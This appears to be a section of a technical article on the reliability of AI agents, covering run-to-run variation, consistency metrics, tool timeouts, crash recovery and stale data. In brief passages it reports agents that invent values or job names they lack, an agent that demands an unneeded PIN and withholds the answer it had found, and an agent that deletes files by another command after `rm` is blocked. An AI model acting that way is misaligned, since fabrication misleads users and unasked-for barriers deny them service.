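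It also weakens rules that block actions by name. If the harness refuses every call to `refund_payment` and no other tool moves money, the agent can't issue refunds. But if a developer blocks `rm`, the usual shell command for deleting files, the agent can still use `find . -delete`, `git clean -fdx` or a line of Python that removes a folder. It may do so without trying to evade the rule, because trying another command after an error is ordinary problem-solving. The PocketOS agent deleted its volume with a request to Railway's API, which a rule about `rm` wouldn't have matched. A list of permitted commands is stricter, but if it includes Python, the agent can still do almost anything.

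### Sampling and rounding

For each new token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time.

Even at temperature 0, a language model often gives different answers to the same request. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported on 1,000 runs of the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" on a large Qwen model at that setting. The runs produced 80 different answers. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

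The same request can lead to different actions because of rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first sum, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and for speed it may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. That size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one gets the higher probability.

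Thinking Machines Lab found that when a model generates text, the same batch always gives the same result, so the differences don't come from processor cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers came out identical. With this change, a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers, built on this work. Developers who rent a model from a provider can't change these calculations themselves.

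A difference of one token can lead to a different action, because everything the model writes afterward depends on it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded. Both began with a call to the same shell tool, so a log that recorded only tool names would show no difference at that step.

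Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the point where runs diverged but did not prevent it. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, runs typically first differed at token 56 instead of token 5. Overall scores still varied between runs at least as much as before, and in one harness the model solved 20% of tasks, down from 31%. Bjarnason and colleagues used older open-weight models, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but the rounding problem affects any model on a server that changes its calculations with the batch.

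### Why fixing the model isn't enough

If a provider removes both the random sampling and the rounding differences, the model always gives the same output for the same input. But an agent rarely gets exactly the same input twice.

| What differs between two runs | Example in the refund task | What removes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The model writes "damaged" instead of "broken" | Temperature 0 |
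| Rounding | The server is busier | Calculations that don't depend on the batch |
| Wording and order | The staff member phrases the request differently, or the tools come in another order | Fixed text, where the developer controls it |
| Tool results | The order record has a new delivery status | Recorded results, in tests |
| Earlier actions | The order record already shows a refund | Resetting the data, in tests |

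The order in which actions are listed can affect which one a model chooses. In the RetryBench tasks without a key, Liu and colleagues offered the models four actions after the timeout: retry, stop, wait, or leave the outcome unresolved. They tried all 24 orders, and half of the prompts also labelled the evidence as weak.

| Model | Evidence labelled weak | Chose to retry, listed first | Chose to retry, listed later |
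|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Yes | 38 of 48 | 139 of 144 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 39 of 48 | 142 of 144 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 27 of 48 | 112 of 144 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 28 of 48 | 123 of 144 |

Putting "retry" first in the list of options made agents 17 to 27 percentage points less likely to choose it, whereas a habit of taking the first option would have made them more likely to. Most of the drop came from two of the four tasks, starting an automated build and posting a review comment. Liu and colleagues don't explain the effect or argue that retrying less is better here. But the order carried no information about whether a retry was safe, so it should not have affected the choice. A developer who reorders the options to tidy the list could change how often an agent repeats a write.

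Wording has a similar effect. Rabanser and colleagues had a model reword each task in five ways, keeping its meaning but imitating real users' typos, abbreviations and fragments. Some models lost much more accuracy than others. Changes to the format of tool results, such as reordered fields or another date style, had little effect on most models. The reworded requests also reduced accuracy less in a customer service test with few tools than in one where agents browse the open web. Rabanser and colleagues think this is probably because a slightly misread request in the first test still leads to one of a few valid calls, while on the web it can start a completely different search.

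No model setting removes the causes in the last two rows of the table. A single new timestamp in a tool result changes the model's input, so software that restarts an agent after a crash can't count on even a deterministic model to write the same calls again. And if an earlier run has already refunded the customer, the second run should act differently, because repeating the first run exactly would refund her twice.

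Determinism makes an agent's mistakes easier to reproduce and fix, but it doesn't make the agent more accurate. If a deterministic model misreads an order record, it will misread the record in every run with that input.

### Ten drafts and ten bookings

Variation between runs is useful when a model only returns text, because the user can generate several drafts, keep the best and delete the rest. If each draft has a 50% chance of being good, the chance that ten independent drafts include at least one good one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts pass@*k*.

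Suppose an agent is asked to book one hotel room, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. Ten attempts would produce nine bookings on average. Stopping after the first success is better, but the harness has to recognise that success, and earlier failed attempts may also have changed something, such as by booking the right hotel for the wrong night. In tests by Li and colleagues, an average of about 10% of each model's failures were runs in which the agent successfully made a change but left the data in the wrong state. If the harness simply starts again after such a failure, the wrong booking remains.

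A harness can keep some of the benefit by sampling before it acts. Since a tool call is only text until the harness executes it, the model can write the call ten times, and the harness can execute the most common version once. This works only one step at a time, because the model needs the real result before it can write the next call. It also doesn't help when all ten versions contain the same mistake, such as treating a production volume as part of staging.

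The other option is to give each attempt its own copy of the environment. Thinkingbox, Li and colleagues' test environment for business tasks, restores the same starting data before every attempt and opens a separate tool session for each. Otherwise, an attempt could find database rows or side effects left by another, which would make the scores unreliable.

Copies can also work outside tests. Ten coding agents can each edit their own copy of a project, and the developer can keep one result and delete the other nine. But a travel agency can't copy a hotel chain's booking system. Even if its agent rehearsed on a simulation, someone would still have to make the chosen booking on the real system, where another guest may have taken the last room. Copies therefore let people discard rejected attempts, but the final change still happens only once, on a real system that may differ from the copy.

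### The chance that every attempt succeeds

A company that can't discard failed attempts needs to know how likely an agent is to succeed every time. Pass^*k* measures this as the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues credit the measure to Yao and colleagues, who introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench. In that test, agents handle requests from airline and shop customers, and a program checks the final state of the database.

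If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

If an agent has a *p* = 0.9 chance of succeeding on each of *k* = 8 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding on all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 99.999999%.

Testers don't know *p*, so they estimate pass^*k* from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *m* runs of a task, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes:

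C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The score for a whole test is the average of this value over its tasks. With nine successes in ten runs, nine of the 45 possible groups of eight runs leave out the failure, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.20. A different set of ten runs may contain no failures and give an estimate of 1. If the true success rate is 0.9, the estimates average 0.43 over many such sets.

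An average isn't enough to work out pass^*k*. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth also has an average of 0.9, but its pass^8 is 0.9 too. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates three things that a single score combines: variation between runs of one task, differences between tasks, and the uncertainty from having few runs.

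Rabanser and colleagues prefer an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks, because its owner can find those tasks and assign them to staff. They contrast this with an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, so customers with identical requests get different answers. Their preference makes sense once the owner knows which tasks the agent fails. Until then, a consistent failure is worse for the affected customer, because asking again never helps.

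### Consistency in current agents

Thinkingbox has 507 tasks in areas such as insurance claims, hotel bookings and staff accounts. An attempt passes only if the agent makes every required change and no others. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each model.

| Model | Average success, one attempt | Tasks with 20 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
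| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by only one percentage point on a single attempt, but GPT-6 Astra completes more than twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 completes more tasks on all 20 attempts than its single-attempt success rate of 66.5% might suggest. If every task had that same chance of success, the model would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.03% of them. Most of its successes must therefore come from tasks that it almost always completes.

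Qwen3.8-27B is much less consistent. It succeeded at least once on 89.4% of the tasks, and about 78% of tasks had both successes and failures. Some of this variation comes from a simulated customer, which may phrase its answers to the agent's questions differently each time.

Some failures in other tests also look more like lapses than missing knowledge. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. Of 876 combinations of model and task, 31% had mixed results. When an agent skipped a required step in a failed run, it often completed that step in another run of the same task. This happened for 44% to 89% of the skipped steps, depending on the model.

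When a test is repeated, the results often vary on only some of its tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), the median task's score barely changed between runs, but of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed in all five repeats. High scores can also hide this variation. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of solving a scientific programming task at least once in three attempts, but a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times.

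Researchers disagree about whether better models solve this. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and averaged the scores. Five successes or five failures both give 1, because the score deliberately excludes ability, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Outcome consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order.

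*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) found, by contrast, that a stronger model mostly turned occasional successes into reliable ones. In its test, agents look for the cause of a fault in a software system, with three runs per case. Moving from OpenAI's smaller model Luna to the larger Sol raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

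The tests differ too much to settle the question. Diagnosing a fault mainly requires reading data, while the customer service test that Rabanser and colleagues used includes refunds and changed bookings. The newest models in their study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The Thinkingbox results suggest that some newer models have become fairly consistent even when changing data, but they don't suggest that consistency rises with accuracy. GPT-5.4 has a higher average there than GPT-6 Astra, at 65.4%, and Kimi-K3 nearly matches GPT-6 Astra's average but is far less consistent.

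### Different steps, same result

Two runs can also take different steps and still end with the same effects. In LIMBO, repeated runs agreed on the first action after a timeout 82% of the time, but on whether an effect was duplicated 96% of the time. For duplication, Li also reports a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.90. Together with the 96% agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in roughly 60% of episodes. The models ran with their providers' default sampling settings, so this stability didn't depend on setting the temperature to 0.

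One reason is that the agent's choices often had little effect on the result, as with redelivery to a tool that accepts no key. Both runs also face the same fault, and the tester compares only whether a duplicate occurred. A Thinkingbox attempt can fail in many more ways, through a missed question, a wrong record or an extra change. How much an agent varies therefore depends on the task and on what the tester compares.

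High agreement between runs doesn't show that an agent is safe, because two runs that both charge the customer twice count as agreeing. Agreement across a few runs is also weak evidence that the agent will always act the same way. If an agent deletes the wrong record in one run out of 50, a tester who runs the task five times has about a 90% chance of missing it.

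## Slow tools, long tasks and restarts

A developer can work out the longest likely wait for a text call in advance, but not for an agent that takes different steps, and so a different amount of time, on each run. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured one large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writing 21 tokens a second. At that speed, a text reply capped at 2,000 tokens takes at most about 95 seconds to write.

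### Why the running time has no limit

An agent's total running time is

*T* = Σ (*mᵢ* + *tᵢ* + *hᵢ*), summed over steps *i* = 1 to *N*

Here *mᵢ* is the time the model spends writing at step *i*, *tᵢ* the time its tools take, and *hᵢ* the time the agent waits for a person. *N* isn't fixed in advance, because the model chooses after each result whether to call another tool. A harness can cap *N*, as LIMBO does at 40 tool calls, but this doesn't limit *tᵢ* or *hᵢ*. A single call may run for an hour, and the agent may wait all weekend for a manager to approve a refund.

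Chang and colleagues measured this on ten agent applications, including a document search system, coding agents, a desktop agent, and a research agent that runs machine learning experiments. The average request led to 14 model calls and 25 tool calls. Running times ranged from seconds to several hours, and coding tasks often took more than ten minutes. In five of the ten applications, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. They took over 70% of the time in the desktop agent and 90% in the research agent, so speeding up the model could cut the research agent's running time by a tenth at most.

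Delays also vary within a single run. In one coding task, the slowest command (installing a software package) took 171 times as long as the fastest (a small text edit), though both went through the same shell tool. A time limit short enough to suit the edit would cut off every installation, and one long enough for the installation would hardly ever catch a stuck edit.

People cause the longest waits. Chang and colleagues examined a day's records from a coding agent in commercial use, covering 35,037 sessions. The median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime and spent the rest waiting for an approval, a new instruction or another agent. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight.

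### What a heavy tail does to a time limit

*SPORK* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports tool-call times for BrowseComp, a test in which agents search the web for obscure facts. Half of the calls returned within 1.19 seconds, but one in 20 took at least 70 seconds. If an unfinished call had the same chance of finishing in each second, with the same median, only one in 20 would take longer than about 5 seconds, and a 70-second delay would practically never happen.

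With a tail this heavy, the typical delay is a poor guide to the total. The slowest 5% of calls add at least 0.05 × 70 = 3.5 seconds to the average, so the average is at least about three times the median. If delays are independent, a task with 20 calls has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of including at least one of these slow calls, which will probably take longer than most of the others put together.

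Any time limit is then a compromise. A limit of 70 seconds abandons one working call in 20, and a longer limit makes the agent wait longer for calls that will never finish. On BrowseComp, abandoning a call does little harm because the agent is only reading web pages. If a payment service had the same delays, one refund in 20 would time out, and the agent wouldn't know whether the customer had the money.

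### When the time runs out

A tool call over the web usually holds a connection open until the result arrives. *Tasks* (Bansal and Chang, 2025), a proposal to the Model Context Protocol, describes a testing platform at Amazon where one run can last hours, so the client or the server would time out before a single call finished. At the time, the protocol had no way to check the status of an earlier call or retrieve a lost result, so the client could only call the tool again.

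Several layers of software may each have a time limit, and the limits can conflict. Suppose the harness waits 30 seconds for `refund_payment`, while the tool waits 60 seconds for the payment service. If the service takes 45 seconds, the harness reports a timeout to the model and the customer gets the refund 15 seconds later. If the tool's limit is shorter than the harness's, the tool at least has time to report any information it has about the refund.

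A time limit on the whole task can be worse, because it applies regardless of what the agent is doing. If an agent billing 200 customers is stopped after ten minutes, it may have charged only 130 of them. The agent's permissions can also expire partway through. If a login token lasts an hour and a half-finished job waits overnight for approval, the service may refuse the second half. A token that never expires avoids this, but PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed more than anyone needed.

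Cancelling the call doesn't help either, because it doesn't bring back money that has already moved.

A time limit is also a crude way to catch an agent that keeps repeating the same failed steps. Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, describe a run in which a simulated customer asked Grok 4.6 for the status of an order. The agent asked for a PIN, which the task didn't require. The customer, played by another language model, had no PIN in its instructions and made one up. The agent tried to log in with it 18 times, and the service rejected every attempt. Meanwhile, it looked up the order once and got the status, "Delivered", but it never told the customer. It kept asking for the same credentials until the 600-second limit ended the run.

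The simulated customer was partly to blame, and the run comes from an earlier version of the test. In the published results, with a limit of 1,200 seconds, none of the 16 systems timed out on any of the 555 tasks. But the case shows that you can tell little from a timeout about the work that came before it. The agent had its answer, and a rule that stopped it after the third identical rejection would have saved most of the ten minutes.

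### Outcomes that don't exist yet

Sometimes the agent has to wait because the result it needs doesn't exist yet. After a shop submits a card payment, the payment later either settles, meaning the shop gets its money, or fails. Until then, no query can reveal the result. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates this situation with an agent that has to decide whether to ship an order before the customer cancels it. Every action takes simulated time. In one example, the message reporting the settlement gets lost on its way to two of the shop's systems.

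| Time | What happens | What the agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | The shop submits the payment | |
| 120 s | The agent receives the case | The processor's status page shows "submitted", and a direct check returns "unknown" |
| 300 s | The payment settles | The direct check returns "settled", but the status page doesn't change |
| 360 s | The bank posts its next batch | The bank feed shows the money |
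| 600 s | The customer cancels if the order hasn't shipped | |

An agent that trusts the status page may submit the payment again under a new key. The first payment still settles at 300 seconds, so the customer pays twice. If the agent instead waits and repeats the direct check, it can ship well before the deadline.

Sharma compared several hand-written policies on 321 such cases, running each case five times with different faults. The losses are relative to a policy given advance information about when and how each payment will resolve.

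| Policy | Exactly right | Right in all five runs | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship as soon as the ledger shows an entry | 65.7% | 32.7% | $163.61 |
| Read the shop's systems in a loop, then decide | 54.0% | 17.4% | $128.19 |
| Do nothing irreversible until the direct check gives a result | 85.4% | 85.4% | $31.37 |

The first policy is right more often than the second because payments usually settle, but it loses more money because its mistakes are expensive. Sharma also included 45 pairs of orders that look identical when the agent receives them, though in each pair one payment will settle and the other will fail. On these pairs the policy that ships early did worst, losing an average of $113.07 on orders that settled and $393.99 on orders that failed.

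Waiting can also lose money when the outcome arrives only after the shipping deadline. In those cases, the cautious policy was never exactly right and lost $245.16 per case. In the simulation, goods cost 60% of the order's value. Leaving out fees, shipping a $100 order gains $40 if the payment settles and loses $60 if it fails. An agent that reaches the deadline without an answer therefore has to estimate the chance of settlement, and should ship only if that chance is above 60%.

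Language models did well in Sharma's test. On a smaller set of 86 runs, Gemini 3.6 Flash was exactly right 93.0% of the time, the same as the cautious policy, though it lost $13.99 per run compared with $6.30 for the policy. Across the three Gemini models that completed the test, only 0.4% of runs included an irreversible action before the outcome existed. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated more than half of the writes that committed late. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but one likely reason for the gap is that Sharma's direct check returns "unknown" for a pending payment, while LIMBO's tools return a list without the item. Sharma also told the models that a submitted payment has no outcome until the processor produces one.

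### A handle for work in progress

A server can avoid holding a connection open during a long job by immediately returning a job identifier, which the client uses to check on the job later. The Model Context Protocol added an experimental version of this in 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, it became a separate extension called Tasks in the July 2026 revision, and support varies between programs.

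Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, the server decides for each tool call whether to return a result or a task. A task comes with an identifier, a state, a suggested interval between checks and a lifetime. The client then polls, requesting the state repeatedly until the task ends. It should save the identifier to disk so it can resume polling after a crash. Each of the five states leaves some question unresolved for an agent that requested a write.

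| State | Meaning | What the client still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the request | When it will finish |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer from the client | Whether anyone will give one |
| `completed` | The call produced a result | Whether the action succeeded, until it reads the result |
| `failed` | The call ended in a protocol error | Whether part of the work took effect first |
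| `cancelled` | The request was cancelled before it completed | How much the server had done by then |

The third row is easy to get wrong. If the bank declines a refund and the tool reports this as an error, the task still counts as completed, because the specification reserves `failed` for errors in the protocol itself.

Cancellation is only a request. Under the specification, "a server is not obligated to actually stop the work", and a task may finish normally after the client has cancelled it. The client may also delete everything it knows about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. Deleting that record is fine if the task was fetching a weather report, but a client that cancels a refund should keep checking until the task reaches a final state. It has to check before the task's lifetime runs out, since the server may then mark the task as failed and delete it.

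A lost reply can still cause trouble when a task starts. The server has to create the task before it sends the identifier, so if that first reply is lost, the job runs but the client has no identifier to ask about it with. Calling the tool again may start a second job. In Bansal and Chang's design, the client chose the identifier, so it could have asked about the task even without a reply, and it could also request a list of tasks. The Model Context Protocol's final proposal removed the list because, without sessions, a server often can't tell which tasks belong to which caller, and a list might show one customer's jobs to another. A tool can avoid starting a second job by accepting an idempotency key and returning the existing task when the same key arrives again.

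The harness should do the polling, because models are unreliable at it. Bansal and Chang describe a research tool at Amazon that developers had split into one tool to start a report and another to fetch it. The agent sometimes checked once, wrote that it was waiting, and ended its turn. Nothing happened then until the user sent another message. Another team found that its model invented job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first.

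### Calls repeated with an answer attached

A tool may need an answer from the user before it can start, such as whether to refund the card or give store credit. Since the protocol no longer keeps sessions, the server returns the question as its result. The client gets the user's answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached. The protocol's term for this is "multi round-trip request".

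This makes repeated calls part of normal operation, which is risky if the tool has already written something. Suppose `refund_payment` notifies the warehouse to expect a return and then requests an answer about store credit. The repeated call includes the answer, but the tool runs from the beginning and notifies the warehouse again. Tool developers should therefore have the tool request all the answers it needs before its first write.

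Once a task is running, the client answers the server's questions through a separate request, `tasks/update`. Each question has its own key, which the server can't reuse within the same task, and the server should ignore answers to questions it has already settled. An earlier draft let the client send answers along with a status check. The designers separated the two because a client that repeated a status check after a lost reply could have submitted the same answer twice.

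### Working on something else

While a slow tool runs, an agent can work on another task, provided it keeps track of what it is still waiting for. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models two or three unrelated tasks at once and delaying every tool's reply. GPT-4.1, the best of the 19 models, completed every task correctly in 38% of the 712 cases.

The scoring accounts for part of that low figure. GPT-4.1 got 67% of the individual tasks right. If its successes were independent, it would complete both of two tasks 45% of the time and all of three 30% of the time, so 38% is about as expected. Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

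Weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived, and sometimes made up the values they were waiting for. If the invented value is a file size, the next call probably just fails, but if it is an account number, the call may send money to a stranger. A harness can prevent this for results it tracks by blocking any call that depends on an unfinished one, but it can't easily detect that a plausible account number is invented.

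### Starting before the model has decided

The harness can also save time by guessing the next tool call and starting it early. Bai and colleagues' system copies the model just after it begins to reason and forces the copy to write a tool call immediately. If the copy is confident enough, the system executes that call while the original model is still reasoning. If the original then writes exactly the same call, the result is ready. Otherwise, the system discards the result and runs the original's call. With Qwen3-32B on GAIA, a test of research questions, this cut the 95th percentile of the time per question from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds.

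A wrongly guessed web search only wastes some computing time, but discarding the result of a wrongly guessed refund doesn't return the money. Early guesses are often wrong in their details. On GAIA, the copy got all the arguments right only 7.6% of the time at the very start of the model's reasoning and 97.5% of the time by the end, when there was little time left to save. The copy is also forced to write a call on turns where the model would have made none. Bai and colleagues looked at 11 such turns in a customer service test and judged that the model should have made the call in nine of them. Even so, with a tool that moves money, the system would make payments the model had not decided on.

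*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting guessed commands change files, but only in a private copy of the workspace. When the agent reaches that step, the system checks that the agent has issued the same command, that the files the command read haven't changed since, and that the result and the changes are still valid. The system applies the changes to the real workspace only after these checks pass, in the order the agent issued the commands. For example, if the agent has edited a file since the system ran an early syntax check on it, the system discards the result and runs the check again.

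In the long coding sessions that Yu and colleagues examined, tools ran for an average of 9,315 seconds, more than two and a half hours, so there is considerable time to save. Their system worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three coding tests. It accepted no wrong result in 4,010 checks, which puts the true error rate below about 0.07% with 95% confidence, at least for this kind of work.

These gains apply only to what the system can copy. It blocks guessed commands from sending anything over the network, and it never starts an irreversible action early. An agent that mostly compiles code can benefit a lot, but one that mostly sends email and issues refunds would still do most of its writes one at a time.

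### Restarting without starting over

The longer a task runs, the more likely a crash becomes. If crashes happen at random at an average rate λ, and each one sends the agent back to the beginning, the expected time to finish a task of length *L* is (e^(λ*L*) − 1)/λ. With one crash every ten hours on average, a one-hour task takes an expected 1.05 hours, a ten-hour task 17 and a 20-hour task 64. Saving progress every hour would cut the ten-hour task to about 10.5 hours. Each restart from the beginning may also repeat changes the agent has already made. Chang and colleagues conclude that agents need a low-overhead way to save their progress and resume. Saving progress this way also lets an operator shut an agent down while it waits overnight for an approval.

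Durable execution is the usual way to resume a task after a crash. The system records the result of each step in a database as soon as the step finishes. After a crash, it runs the program again from the top, but for any step with a recorded result, it returns that result instead of carrying out the step again.

| Step | What happens | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness looks up order 1182 | $40 paid by card, no refund |
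| 2 | The model chooses the next action | `refund_payment`, $40 |
| 3 | The harness executes the refund | The refund number |
| 4 | The model writes the email | The text of the email |
| 5 | The harness sends the email | A confirmation |

If the server crashes after step 3, the restarted program gets the first three results from the record and carries on with the email, so the customer receives only one refund.

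Suppose the developer records only what the tools return, because the model can write its part again. After the crash, the model sees the same order at step 2 but this time requests a replacement kettle instead of a refund. The system then has a recorded refund and a request for a replacement. If it matches results to steps by position, it returns the refund number as the result of the replacement order, and the model tells the customer that a kettle is on its way when nobody has sent one. If it matches them by content, it finds no record of a replacement and orders one, so the customer gets both the money and a kettle. The program therefore has to record the model's output before the harness acts on it. If the crash comes before the program records the output, the model can safely write a new one, because the harness hasn't acted on the old one.

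Replay also relies on the program staying the same. If a developer adds a fraud check between steps 1 and 2 while an agent waits for approval, the restarted program's steps no longer match its record. The simplest precaution is to let tasks already under way finish on the old version.

### A crash between the effect and its record

Even if the system records each step, a crash can leave the record wrong. Suppose the payment service refunds the customer at step 3, but the server crashes before the system writes the refund number to its database. The record then ends at step 2, just as it would if the refund had never happened. If the system writes the record first, a crash can leave a record of a refund that nobody made. The system can rule out both errors only if the effect and the record are in the same database, which can save both or neither. It can't do this for a refund, because it can't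 store its records in the payment company's database.

Developers therefore have to choose which mistake they prefer. Amazon's toolkit for durable programs lets them choose for each step. The default setting, at-least-once, reruns interrupted steps. With the other setting, at-most-once, the toolkit records that a step is starting before running it, and after a crash it treats a step that started but didn't finish as failed.

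| When the server crashes | At least once | At most once |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the payment service | One refund | No refund |
| After the refund, before the record | Two refunds, or one if both requests carry the same key | One refund, which the program sees as a failed step |
| After the record | One refund | One refund |

At-least-once execution suits reads, calls to the model, and any write with a saved idempotency key. At-most-once is better for a write without a key, such as a text message, but after an interruption the program has to check whether the write happened or ask a person. The at-most-once setting applies to each attempt separately, so a developer who wants a step to run only once must also switch off automatic retries. Otherwise the system treats the interrupted refund as a failure and retries it.

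### Going back on purpose

Developers also deliberately restore saved states, called checkpoints, for example to let an agent try another approach after a mistake. A checkpoint can include the conversation, the files in the agent's workspace and the programs the agent has installed, but not an email that has already reached a customer. Chang and colleagues count such outside effects as part of the state an agent needs in order to continue correctly.

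If a developer restores the agent to step 2 after the refund has gone through, its history no longer shows the refund, and the model may issue another. An idempotency key created after the checkpoint is lost too, so the new request gets a new key and the payment service accepts it. A manager's one-time approval can also be used twice, because the restored conversation still shows it as unused. The harness should therefore keep its record of writes, keys and used approvals outside the checkpoint, and check that record before the restored agent changes anything.

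## Acting on information that has gone out of date

An agent's history can go out of date even if nobody restores a checkpoint. Suppose the support agent reads order 1182 at 10:00 and finds no refund. At 10:01, while the model is still generating its next action, a staff member refunds the customer by hand. At 10:02 the agent issues its own refund, bringing the customer's total to $80. An idempotency key doesn't prevent this, because the two refunds are separate requests with separate keys.

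If an agent only drafts an email saying that a refund is on its way, and the draft is slightly out of date, someone can correct it. But an agent that saves changes based on old data can destroy newer work. For example, an agent might read a customer's record, change the address and save the whole record. If a colleague corrected the phone number after the agent read the record but before it saved, the save will restore the old number.

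### Facts without a date

A tool result stays in the model's input as text. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a fixed premise that the agent keeps using until it reads the data again or is notified of a change. A result such as "refunds: none" doesn't show whether the harness checked ten seconds ago or yesterday.

Adding timestamps helps only modestly. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on conversations that end with a question about something the agent had already looked up. Human annotators had judged whether the agent should look again, given how much time had passed and how quickly such information changes. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none scored more than 65% with them. With timestamps, most models called tools more often, even when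 the annotators thought it unnecessary. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, as if they were judging elapsed time by the number of messages.

Newer models may do better, since these date from 2025 or earlier and the small ones that Cheng and colleagues trained on such cases improved greatly. A harness can also catch outdated information without relying on the model, by recording the time of each read and repeating old reads before allowing a write.

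Summaries can make outdated information even harder to spot. When a harness shortens a long conversation, "no refund as of 10:00" may become "no refund", without the time. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the memory search favours it.

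### Between the check and the action

Sometimes a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program then acts on the old result. Security researchers call this fault "time of check to time of use". The gap between checking and acting is usually much longer for an agent than for ordinary software, because the model reasons between the two steps. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) say this reasoning takes seconds to minutes, while a tool runs in milliseconds.

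Lilienthal and Hong's *Mind the Gap* (2025) was the first study of this problem in language-model agents. They took 97 tasks from a test with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, then removed those about prompt injection and those with fewer than two tool calls. In 56 of the remaining 66 tasks, a later call relied on information from an earlier call that could have changed since. They then tested three defences, mainly with GPT-4o.

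| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring | Software stops pairs of calls that GPT-4o marked as risky from the tools' descriptions | It detected 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned |
| Fusing tools | One tool checks and acts without going back to the model in between | The average gap in the Slack tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

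With all three together, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. If each task ran once, that is a drop from about eight runs to five, too small to prove much. The study also counts opportunities for harm, whether or not the data actually changed. Fusing looks the most useful of the three, but it works only if a programmer can write the condition in advance. For example, a single tool can check that no refund exists and then issue one. If the refund depends on whether the complaint seems fair, the model has to judge that between reading the complaint and issuing the refund.

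A review of research on the security of coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only one other paper on this gap. That paper, *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser. In one task, the agent has to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, but the price on the page changes from $500 to $700 while the model is deciding. All ten agents failed. Three of them coped when an advertisement loaded late and moved the buttons, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, but that doesn't help when only the price changes.

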